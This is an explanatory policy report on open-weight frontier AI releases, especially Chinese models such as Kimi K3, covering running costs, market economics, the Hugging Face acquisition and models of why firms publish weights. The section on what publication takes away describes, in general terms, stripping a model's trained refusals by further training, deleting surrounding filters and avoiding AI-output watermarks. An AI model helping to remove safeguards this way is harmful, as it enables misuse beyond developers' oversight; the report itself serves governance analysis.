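# Open and authoritarian-state release of frontier AI models: why it happens and how it can be governed

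## What an open release is and why it is hard to govern

An open release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model without the developer's knowledge. Several companies release open models that come close to the best commercial ones, and most of the strongest open models come from companies under the Chinese government's jurisdiction. Open release has real benefits and serious defenders, but nearly every tool that governments and developers use to control an AI service depends on the developer keeping the weights private.

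### Weights and the machines that run them

To run a language model, a program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. The program is fairly short, and other people can rewrite it. The weights are the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet the weights are stored as files, which can be copied like any others.

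A model's file size is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion weights of two bytes each. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives its size as 51.8 GiB, or 28.8 GiB in a version with about one byte per weight, and a single data-centre chip can hold either. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at roughly half a byte each, the download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

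K3 uses only some of those weights at a time. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes how much of the network is divided into 896 "experts", of which 16 are picked for each token, so each token uses about 104 billion weights. This saves arithmetic but not memory, since the next token may need different experts. Moonshot's documentation therefore recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, a figure that Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) quotes. This recommendation is not a minimum. In *This might be the cheapest GPU type for Kimi K3*, a user named ghostplant posted commands for running the model on one rented server with eight chips, though the claim is unconfirmed.

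Almost nobody can run K3 at home, but a company with a modest budget can rent the hardware it needs. People with less hardware have to use weaker models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that runs on a single server ten points below the top on a composite benchmark index, and the best that runs on a single chip twenty-three points below.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

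The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API, which means training it further to add skills or change its behaviour, but the developer still holds the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public.

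Companies and newspapers often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. An open-source model comes under a free licence, with its code, its weights and enough information about its data for outsiders to study and rebuild it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied the information about data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition. K3 is typical. NVIDIA, which offers the model on its own platform, lists the size of the training data and the way Moonshot collected it as "undisclosed", and the weights come under Moonshot's own licence, the *Kimi K3 License* (2026).

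*K2-Horizon* (2026), by contrast, comes from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team published six models with 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. The models range from 2.2 to 758 gigabytes, and the largest has less than a seventh as many weights as K3.

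For governance, the release of the weights is what matters, because an open-weight model is as hard to recall as an open-source one. Outsiders also have less information when they check an open-weight model, since they can run it but cannot find out what went into it. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the institute's director, James Landay, dismisses releasing weights without data as mere "open distribution", and he is right that withholding the data hurts science.

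### What publication takes away

Suppose a customer of a closed model wants help breaking into a hospital's network. The request goes to the provider's servers, where a filter may block it or the model may refuse it. The provider can keep a record and suspend the account if the attempts continue. If someone finds a prompt that gets past the refusals, the provider can fix the model for all users with a single change. As a last resort, a government can have the whole service shut down. Stanford HAI reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force the American developer Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline.

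If the same person uses a downloaded model instead, the request stays on a machine that they own or rent. The developer has no record of the request and no account to suspend, and a licence that forbids the attack helps only if the developer learns of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer also cannot see patterns of abuse across many users or trace an incident back to its source. A cloud firm that runs the model for customers may notice the misuse, but a malicious user can avoid such firms.

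After an open release, developers also cannot repair every copy of a model, because they can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later version trained from K3, scores 3.5 points higher than K3 in *JFinBench* (2026), a comparison of models on Japanese financial examinations. But the copies of K3 that people downloaded in July keep any faults they had, and anyone who wants to misuse a fault will keep the old files. Faults also spread through derivatives, the models that other people make by altering, shrinking or combining published ones. Tse and colleagues point out that when many products are built on a few base models, one flaw can make them all fail together.

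A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but it cannot undo an open release once others have copied the weights. Developers usually publish weights through a host, a platform such as Hugging Face that stores them for download (the word also covers cloud firms that run published models). A host can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual users, but this does not remove copies already made. Moonshot published K3's weights at midnight UTC on 27 July. On 28 July, by its own account, the cloud firm Hyperstack (2026) had the model answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software. From then on, deleting the model from Hugging Face would not have removed Hyperstack's copy.

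Someone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A model refuses harmful requests mainly because its developer trained it to refuse, and further training can undo this. If a separate filter surrounds the model, the person running it can delete the filter. Researchers have repeatedly removed safeguards in this way, and tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights, remains hard to achieve and hard to measure. Once one skilled person has removed the safeguards, they can upload the altered model for everyone else. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. Users can also avoid the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text or pictures, because they control the program that would add them.

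Two things limit the danger. Frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability known at a given date, need so much hardware and expertise that Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This seems right for K3 at present, but cheaper chips could change it. They also leave loss of control over AI out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. One of the two organisations behind their framework is Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own models and so has a stake in the answer. Still, the framework argues that an open-weight model should trigger precautions at a lower level of dangerous capability than a closed one, which does not serve Z.ai's interests.

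How much this matters for a particular model depends on its marginal risk, the risk that its release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face, releasing another adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that this reasoning can mislead, because a long series of small additions, each acceptable at the time, can add up to a large risk.

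### What openness gives in return

Open release most obviously benefits researchers, who need a model's weights to study how it arrives at an answer and seldom get them through an API. With the weights, they can also check the developer's claims, repeat its tests and attack the model with the tools a real attacker would use. Network defenders can run a published model on their own machines to look for weaknesses without waiting for a provider's permission.

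Open release also protects privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run the model itself without sending patient or client records to anyone else. It increases competition, since a small firm can build on a published model instead of paying to develop its own, and closed providers have to compete with that model on price. Some uses would hardly exist without open models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

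Finally, someone who holds a copy of a model does not depend on a supplier to keep using it. The order against Anthropic shows why this matters. Customers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lost their service through a decision they had no part in, whereas a customer running K3 on its own servers could not have lost it that way. But this independence covers only the copy they already have, and anyone who wants next year's model still needs a developer willing to publish it and a government that allows the release.

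These benefits can be hard to obtain in practice. In a survey of developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often named the cost of hardware as a difficulty, followed by worries about security, privacy and compliance. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, which makes these unfavorable findings more believable.

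### What makes a release an authoritarian-state release

An authoritarian-state release is a release by a state body, or by a company whose government can stop the release without an effective check by courts or elections. Usually a company decides to release the model, and the government permits, encourages or forbids it. Moonshot, for example, is a private company, as are most of its Chinese competitors, and it decided to publish K3 for its own reasons.

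The Chinese government has recently both encouraged open releases and moved toward controlling them. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, and in the same speech warned about the advance of AI, The Wire China (2026) reported. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) had already found growing concern about abuse of open-source models in a framework that two bodies under China's internet regulator issued in September 2025. The export controls that Beijing drafted in October 2026 do not end open releases, but in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Thorbecke interprets them as a signal that Beijing could.

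The Chinese and US governments can both intervene against AI companies, and Washington took two of Anthropic's models offline. But Anthropic can take the Commerce Department to court, and American voters can replace the government that gave the order, while Moonshot has no comparable recourse.

The term "authoritarian-state release" identifies where the decision to publish a model rests. A legislature in Washington or Brussels can bind companies at home before they publish. With Moonshot, it can mostly just act on the model after it arrives or try to persuade Beijing. The term does not imply that the government ordered the release, that the model contains anything hidden, or that it is more dangerous than an American model of the same ability. It also applies outside China. K2-Horizon, for example, comes from Abu Dhabi, where no election can remove the rulers.

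### From GPT-2 to the Chinese draft controls

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It published larger versions over the following months and the complete model in November. This was an early staged release, in which a developer opens access step by step. Developers still use this method, though nobody would now withhold a model of GPT-2's ability.

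In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta soon began publishing Llama's weights itself, but any developer that shares weights with a large group of trusted people still risks a leak.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025, with 671 billion weights and a licence that allowed free copying and broad reuse (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026). R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Later models have overtaken it, but the present situation began with R1 because it showed that a Chinese company could give away a model close to the best available. In August 2025, OpenAI published its first open-weight models since GPT-2.

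Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model near the level of the strongest closed models, on 16 July 2026. It released the weights on 27 July (still 26 July in America, so sources give both dates). That summer, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned US policymakers in an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for core technology behind the most capable models, including their weights, with easier procedures for open-source technology, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, when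 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote about them.

### The order of the tasks

Since control is much weaker after publication, most of the useful work comes before it. The first task is to identify who builds frontier models and which of them are open developers, meaning companies or institutes that regularly publish the weights of their strongest models. The next is to predict whether a given company will publish and whether an authoritarian government will let it. Another is to estimate the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, so that a government can judge how long it has to prepare.

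A finished model has to undergo testing, most importantly worst-case testing, which measures its dangerous abilities after a skilled team has tried to remove its safeguards and strengthen those abilities. The developer can then decide whether to release the model and in what steps.

Governments can first write rules for developers and hosts at home and decide what to do about models from abroad. They can also try to limit access to chips and rented computing, and to limit distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Several laws impose duties only above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. An agreement between rival governments would reach further but is harder to get. Preparing for a release that nobody stops is the last step, but it takes the longest and has to start early.

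## Who builds frontier models and who gives them away

A survey of the market should start from individual models, because a company may publish one model's weights and withhold the next model's. For each model near the frontier, an analyst needs to know who trained it, which government can stop that company, whether the weights are available and on what terms, who runs the model for paying customers, and where the developer's money comes from.

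A company's nationality is a poor guide to whether it publishes its models. ByteDance and Baidu are both Chinese, but ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026), while Baidu long favoured closed models and now publishes some of its best models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). The list of companies that publish frontier models also changes quickly. Amazon published its first frontier-class open-weight model only in December 2026.

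### Five ways of earning money

The large closed laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell subscriptions to their apps and charge software companies per token for using their APIs. OpenAI and Google also publish some models (gpt-oss and the Gemma family), but not their strongest ones.

Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral publish some models and keep others closed. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can afford to give a model away. Alibaba, which runs China's leading cloud service, has published most of its Qwen models but sold one of the strongest, Qwen 3 Max, only through its API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute over this inside Alibaba in January 2026, between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who worried about API revenue. By July the company had promised to publish Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion weights. Mistral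 sells access to its models and also publishes large ones, most recently one with a trillion weights (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 29 October 2026).

Open start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the American company Reflection have a harder problem, because they need to sell something they also give away. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Webster and Xu, says the Chinese start-ups had earned money only by running their models behind their own APIs, while other hosts sold the same models and kept the proceeds. Moonshot tried to change this with K3's licence. Any business that sells access to the model, and whose group has revenue above $20 million over twelve months, must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud firm exceeds it. A company that uses K3 internally,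 or builds it into its own product, owes nothing under this clause.

Sellers of chips and cloud services profit from any model that needs their machines. Ergo, which Amazon published in December, has 1.1 trillion weights. Anyone can download it, but Amazon expects many users to rent its servers to run it, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives this as the reason for the release. Nvidia has published more than 500 models. Its biggest customers include the large closed laboratories, which have the strongest reason to design their own chips, so Jon Peddie Research argues that Nvidia gains from a market with many developers and no dominant one.

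The last group builds products on other companies' models. Cursor, for example, charges programmers for a coding tool and pays for the models it runs on. After Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor's access to its models from November 2026 (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). A start-up in this position can fall back on an open model if the model is good enough and the start-up can find someone to run it.

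Some companies belong in more than one group. Google sells cloud services as well as closed models, and Alibaba fits at least two of the descriptions above. The groups therefore describe lines of business better than whole companies.

### Investment, revenue and prices

In 2025 the four biggest American technology companies put $350 billion or more into AI. The comparable Chinese companies spent less than $40 billion between them. Cheung and Wang take both figures from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Much of the American money went into data centres that also run models for customers, including customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the figures do not measure what each side spent on training models.

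Revenue is even more lopsided. NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* puts annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) in mid-2026 at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. In August, the figure was $1.6 billion for Z.ai, just over $1 billion for Moonshot and $800 million for MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Together, the three Chinese companies had about 3% of the combined revenue of the two American ones.

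They are growing fast, though. Moonshot's figure was $300 million in June, before K3, and its internal forecast is $2 billion by the end of the year. These numbers come from unnamed people familiar with Moonshot, which was raising money at a $50 billion valuation, so they deserve some caution. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's model, and selling the answers as Moonshot's. If that is true, some of the revenue does not reflect demand for Kimi.

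Revenue does not guarantee profit either. Fees in China are so low that a company can lose more money with every user it gains, according to Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*, which draws on the *New York Times*. An analyst at Counterpoint Research told the paper that an open model "is not a complete business model", and that a stock-market listing can pay for the next round of training but not for every round after it.

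Open models cost their users less. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and $15 per million tokens of output. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that this is about a third of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens of input and $3 per million tokens of output for Ergo. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two earlier studies that found open models selling for 70 to 90% less than closed ones of equal ability.

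On the day K3 was released, Willison (2026) found seven providers selling it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Most charged exactly what Moonshot charged. The licence probably explains why they did not undercut each other even though they could all download the model, since a host that needs Moonshot's agreement is badly placed to start a price war with it. However, prices from a single day are weak evidence.

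List prices can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that in Amazon's own test, an average software task cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro's token prices are similar to K3's, that gap is much smaller than the difference in list prices.

### Downloads, derivatives and paid use

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to July 2026, more than any other country's, according to Xinhua. In an earlier count by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, which covered only downloads of new models, Chinese developers had 17% and American ones 15.8%, according to a *Financial Times* article summarized by the Russian news agency TASS in November 2025. Because the two counts cover different sets of downloads, they can't be compared to measure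 growth in the Chinese share.

Downloads are a bad measure of use. Xinhua also reports more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight language models, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Automated systems often download the same files again each time they start a new machine, and many people try a model only once. But each of the seven providers selling K3 needs to download the weights only once to serve all its customers. Download counts therefore understate the use of very large models and overstate the use of small ones. Closed models have no downloads, so a share of downloads is never a share of the whole AI market.

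Derivatives are better evidence of what developers build on. Qwen had more than 100,000 on Hugging Face by March 2026, the largest family on the platform, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. But that count includes many copies that were only compressed or converted to another file format, and it omits derivatives that companies keep private. Uploaders normally name the parent model themselves, and nobody checks. A start-up that sells a fine-tuned Qwen under its own brand may never mention Alibaba. K3's licence imposes branding duties only on companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. An analyst who wants to know how far a country depends on Chinese models has to ask the companies that sell products there.

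Paid use comes closest to showing what people value. The Indian Express reports that US businesses account for 30 to 46% of the tokens that enterprises process with Chinese open-weight models through gateways such as OpenRouter. This figure doesn't show what share of American use goes to Chinese models. It also leaves out companies that run a model themselves or buy directly from its developer. And token counts overstate the importance of wordy models. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which makes a free program for running language models, warns that K3 "thinks a lot before it answers".

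### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $1 billion of this is equity meant to retain staff, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and most of the releases described here were distributed through it. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

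Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will accept models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. Openly breaking that promise would be foolish, since developers could leave and take much of the platform's value with them. More plausibly, Nvidia could favour its own chips in subtler ways, by making models on the platform run fastest on them or making them the simplest option to select. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia will also learn which models are gaining users and which datasets customers download. A rival chipmaker that uses the platform to test and promote its hardware has good reason to dislike this.

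The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two people quoted in NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may not lead to any action.

For governing open releases, it matters more that so many developers depend on one host. Nvidia may be more willing than an independent Hugging Face to remove a model at Washington's request, because the US government decides where Nvidia can sell its chips. Nvidia has already warned investors that government restrictions could hurt the platform. But pressure on Hugging Face would also push Chinese developers towards domestic hosts, which an American order would not reach. Chinese platforms such as AtomGit already have more than 11 million registered users, according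 to the Chinese press.

### What it costs a small firm to run Kimi K3

Who can run an open frontier model depends on how much it costs to run, which is easy to estimate for K3.

A firm of 50 people who each send K3 40 requests a day, 21 working days a month, would make 42,000 requests a month. An average request might contain 10,000 tokens of input, such as a few documents or files of code, and produce 2,000 tokens of output, including the reasoning K3 writes before its answer. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the input and the output would each cost three cents. The firm would therefore pay a host about $2,500 a month. Claude Fable 5 would cost roughly three times as much for the same number of tokens.

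To run K3 itself, the firm needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and vLLM's developers write that the model can "barely fit" on them. Sixteen of the older B200 chips also work. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives median rental prices for November 2026: $9.32 an hour for a B300 on demand, $5.02 with a longer commitment, and $7.99 for a B200 on demand. Amazon's October list price for a server with eight B300s was $142.42 an hour, according to Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B300 Pricing*. Hyperstack has also shown K3 running on 32 much older H100s for $64 an hour. A month has about 730 hours, which gives these totals:

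| How the firm gets K3 | Per hour | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| From a host, 42,000 requests | – | $2,500 |
| Eight B300s, median price with commitment | $40 | $29,300 |
| 32 H100s, Hyperstack | $64 | $46,700 |
| Eight B300s, median price on demand | $75 | $54,400 |
| Sixteen B200s, median price on demand | $128 | $93,300 |
| Eight B300s, Amazon | $142 | $104,000 |

The cheapest way of running the model around the clock costs nearly twelve times as much as buying from a host. Renting the eight B300s only during office hours would cut the on-demand bill to about $12,500 a month, still five times the host's price. Buying the server would cost $550,000 to $650,000 by Thunder Compute's estimate, before electricity and liquid cooling. None of these figures includes an engineer to maintain the system or a backup server. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $235,000 a month to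 rent with a commitment.

The host is cheaper because it shares its machines among many customers. On eight chips similar to the B300, vLLM reached 331 tokens a second for a single user, using a small second model to guess several tokens ahead. At that speed, the firm's 42,000 requests would occupy the server for about 70 hours a month, leaving it idle for the other 660. To match the host's price on the cheapest rental, the firm would need to send about 489,000 requests a month. A server that answered one request at a time could not handle that many even running nonstop, so the firm would have to answer several at once, as hosts do.

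These results depend on how much the firm is assumed to use the model. A firm whose programmers leave the model working on long tasks overnight could use ten times as many tokens and come close to breaking even. A hospital might pay the difference to keep its records on machines it controls. But it makes no financial sense for an ordinary small firm to run its own copy of K3, so it is wrong to claim that anyone can run an open frontier model every day.

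The claim is much closer to the truth for someone who needs the model only briefly. Renting eight B300s on demand for four hours costs about $300. Finding them may be harder than paying for them, since only 10% of the B300 listings in Sarı's index had confirmed availability in early November, but the rental doesn't require a large company's budget. This weakens the argument a senior engineer at Z.ai made to Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people can deploy them at a scale that would threaten China's national security. He may be right about running a model for millions of users, but someone who wants help with a single cyberattack can manage with one server rented for an afternoon.

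### Whether open models check concentration

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies argued in a July open letter that open-weight models increase competition in AI, chips, cloud services and applications, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* summarises the letter. Several of the signatories sell the chips and servers that open models run on, so they have a commercial reason to support these models.

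One study that Björkegren cites provides better evidence than the letter. It found that the number of companies and institutes making open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number making closed ones. It also found that open and closed models gain and lose market share in one online marketplace as their relative prices and abilities change. This is how competing products behave, which suggests that a closed laboratory that raised its prices would lose customers to open models, at least for work that both can do.

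The opposite view starts from who controls the computing hardware. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes a market in which a few companies supply the chips, own the clouds and invest in the developers. Britain's competition authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. An open model doesn't change this, because a new developer still needs enormous computing power to train a rival to K3, and a customer who wants to use K3 will usually rent the hardware, directly or through a host.

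Both views are partly right because they describe different parts of the market. Open models have made it cheaper to use AI and easier to switch between suppliers. They have done much less to help new companies train frontier models or run them for the public. In the worked example, the small firm saves about two-thirds by choosing K3 over Claude Fable 5 but still has to pay a host to run it.

According to NDTV Profit, the Chinese start-up Moonshot has been discussing a 30% share of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn by selling its K3 model. If they agree, the American companies will keep the other 70%.

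## Predicting whether a company will publish its weights

A useful forecast is about one model and one deadline, for example whether Alibaba will publish the weights of its next flagship model within six months of launch. It has to start from what the company would gain and lose by publishing that model.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to stop

A company that is behind the leader often loses little by publishing its weights. Few customers will pay for its model while a better one is on sale, but many will try it if the weights are free.

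Other companies publish because they sell something that people use along with the model, such as cloud services or chips. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews earlier research on open-source software and finds that economists mostly point to this motive. But publishing makes money this way only if users buy the other product from the publisher. Someone who runs one of Alibaba's Qwen models on Amazon's servers pays Amazon rather than Alibaba.

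Publishing can also win the trust of developers, who can examine the model and keep their copy. In July 2026 Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against a hacking attack because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (The Straits Times, 2026). Outsiders may also improve a published model or write software that makes it more useful. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) calls the commercial use of openness "strategic market openness" and expects it to last. He also cites critics who call much of it "open washing" because it makes a company look ethical without the transparency that real open source requires.

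The main reason to stop publishing weights is lost sales, which matter more as training gets more expensive. Rivals can also build on published weights. A company may also fear the harm its model could do, or being blamed for it. Ding and Anderson, citing the security firm CrowdStrike, report that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

A company's stated motives are weak evidence, because several motives can lead to the same decision. OpenAI cited the danger of misuse when it stopped publishing its models. Björkegren notes that some observers saw a commercial motive, since the secrecy began just as the models became valuable.

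### Keeping a customer from switching

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a market with three firms over two periods. An incumbent sells access to a model, and a deployer builds an application on it. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model.

The incumbent first chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and a level of openness, η₁, between zero and some maximum. Openness here includes documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better application, which people use more, so Q₁ also measures use. The effort costs the deployer cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), where c is a constant, so greater openness makes adaptation cheaper.

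In the second period, the deployer can stay with the incumbent or switch to the entrant. If it stays, its experience with the incumbent's model divides its costs by 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much it learns from each unit of use. If it switches, it loses that advantage, but the tools and information the incumbent published help it adapt the entrant's model, which divides its costs by 1 + η₁. When the two firms offer the same terms, the deployer therefore stays if kQ₁ is at least η₁.

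The incumbent's best strategy depends on k:

- If the deployer learns little, keeping it would cost too much. The incumbent charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the deployer will leave ("Harvest").
- If the deployer learns more, the incumbent keeps the high fee but restricts openness, so that switching stays expensive ("Defend").
- If the deployer learns a great deal, the incumbent charges the low fee to encourage use. The deployer gains so much experience that it stays even though the model is fairly open ("Dominate").

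The paper's formulas imply that openness can fall and then rise as customers become more attached to a model. In one numerical example with a maximum openness of 1.5, openness is 1.5 when k, which measures this attachment, is 0.1. It is about 0.36 when k is 0.21 and about 1.29 when k is 0.25.

A law that required full openness could backfire in the third case. Because the deployer would leave anyway, the incumbent would have no reason to keep its fee low. In the same example with k at 0.25, the higher fee would cut first-period use from about 5.1 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when this loss outweighs the benefit of cheaper switching later. The trap can disappear if the deployer can take its experience to another model.

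The theory assumes that the two models are equally capable and that the deployer considers only one period at a time. Its weakest assumption for weights is that the incumbent still collects its fee when the model is fully open. A deployer that can download the weights can run them itself or pay another company to host them. Moonshot tries to recover some of that money from hosts through its K3 licence, but a company that publishes under a permissive licence gives it up. The theory therefore applies better to documentation and tools than to weights.

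### Growth against immediate revenue

Habibi considers a company that owns a share of all the applications that could use a language model. It also has a model better than the best free one. In each period it can publish the model permanently or keep it closed and sell access.

If the company publishes, its model's quality, q, grows to q + ψK + φL in the next period. K is the computing that the company puts into using the model, L is the computing that everyone else puts in, and ψ and φ measure how much a unit of each improves the model. A company that publishes earns no fees, but its own applications benefit from the better model. If it keeps the model closed, it earns fees but loses φL, and outsiders' work improves the free rival instead.

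Habibi finds that the company publishes only if its lead over the best free model is below a threshold, because customers will pay more for a larger lead. Habibi also finds that medium-sized companies are the most willing to publish. A small company has few applications that would benefit and needs the fees, while a very large one does so much work on the model that outside help adds little. Even the technology giants seem to fall in the middle. IBM's patent applications on generating text fell into 25% of the technical categories in that field, and Microsoft's fell into 12%.

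Habibi developed the theory after examining 86 models, so these data are not an independent test of it. For each additional 10 points by which a model led the best open model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test scored out of 100, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish its weights. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than others. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, which put them roughly level with non-profit ones. These are correlations, and they cover only models that had test scores. The paper is dated two days after DeepSeek published R1, so its data can't include the Chinese releases that followed.

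The weakest assumption is that a company gets back the improvements outsiders make. A software company can merge a volunteer's correction into its program, but nobody can simply merge thousands of fine-tuned models into the original weights. The company mostly gets back ideas, tools and information about faults.

Habibi's evidence on this point is indirect. He compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with that of 4,800 programmers on unrelated projects. After Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, the researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140%, depending on the method and the period. OpenAI released GPT-4 three weeks later, but a smaller increase remains when the comparison stops before that date. Habibi had no data on who used Llama, and more research activity doesn't show that Meta got a better model as a result.

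### An illustration with a leader and a follower

This example uses invented numbers to show how the threshold works. Suppose the best free model scores 60 on a test, a leader's model scores 80, and a follower's scores 62. Customers will pay $50 million a year for each point by which a closed model beats the best free one. Publishing brings in no fees, but it is worth $300 million a year to either company in cloud sales and outside improvements, as long as its model beats the best free one.

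| Situation | Lead in points | Value if closed | Value if published | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (80 against 60) | 20 | $1,000 million | $300 million | Keep closed |
| Follower (62 against 60) | 2 | $100 million | $300 million | Publish |
| Follower's next model (75 against 62) | 13 | $650 million | $300 million | Keep closed |
| Leader, after a third company publishes a model that scores 76 | 4 | $200 million | $300 million | Publish |

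Both companies should publish when their lead is under six points. Either can change its policy without changing its opinion of openness. The follower stops publishing because its own model improves, and the leader starts publishing because someone else's free model improves.

The third row overstates the follower's sales, though, because its customers could also buy the leader's model. If that competition pushed the follower's price below about $23 million a point, the follower would do better to keep publishing. Habibi's theory also omits this competition, since it assumes that the only alternative to the company's model is a free one. This is a serious gap when the theory is applied to Chinese companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

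### What a legal definition of openness changes

Some laws reduce compliance costs for models that count as open. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from certain disclosure and documentation duties, but not if the developer charges for them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how the legal definition of "open" affects the decision to publish.

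They put openness on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator chooses a threshold, θ, and imposes a cost, p, on any model below it. A developer chooses how open to make a model of quality α₀, and a specialist fine-tunes it to quality α₁ and shares the revenue. If the final quality is the same either way, the developer is indifferent between keeping the model closed and just meeting the threshold when

p = θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁].

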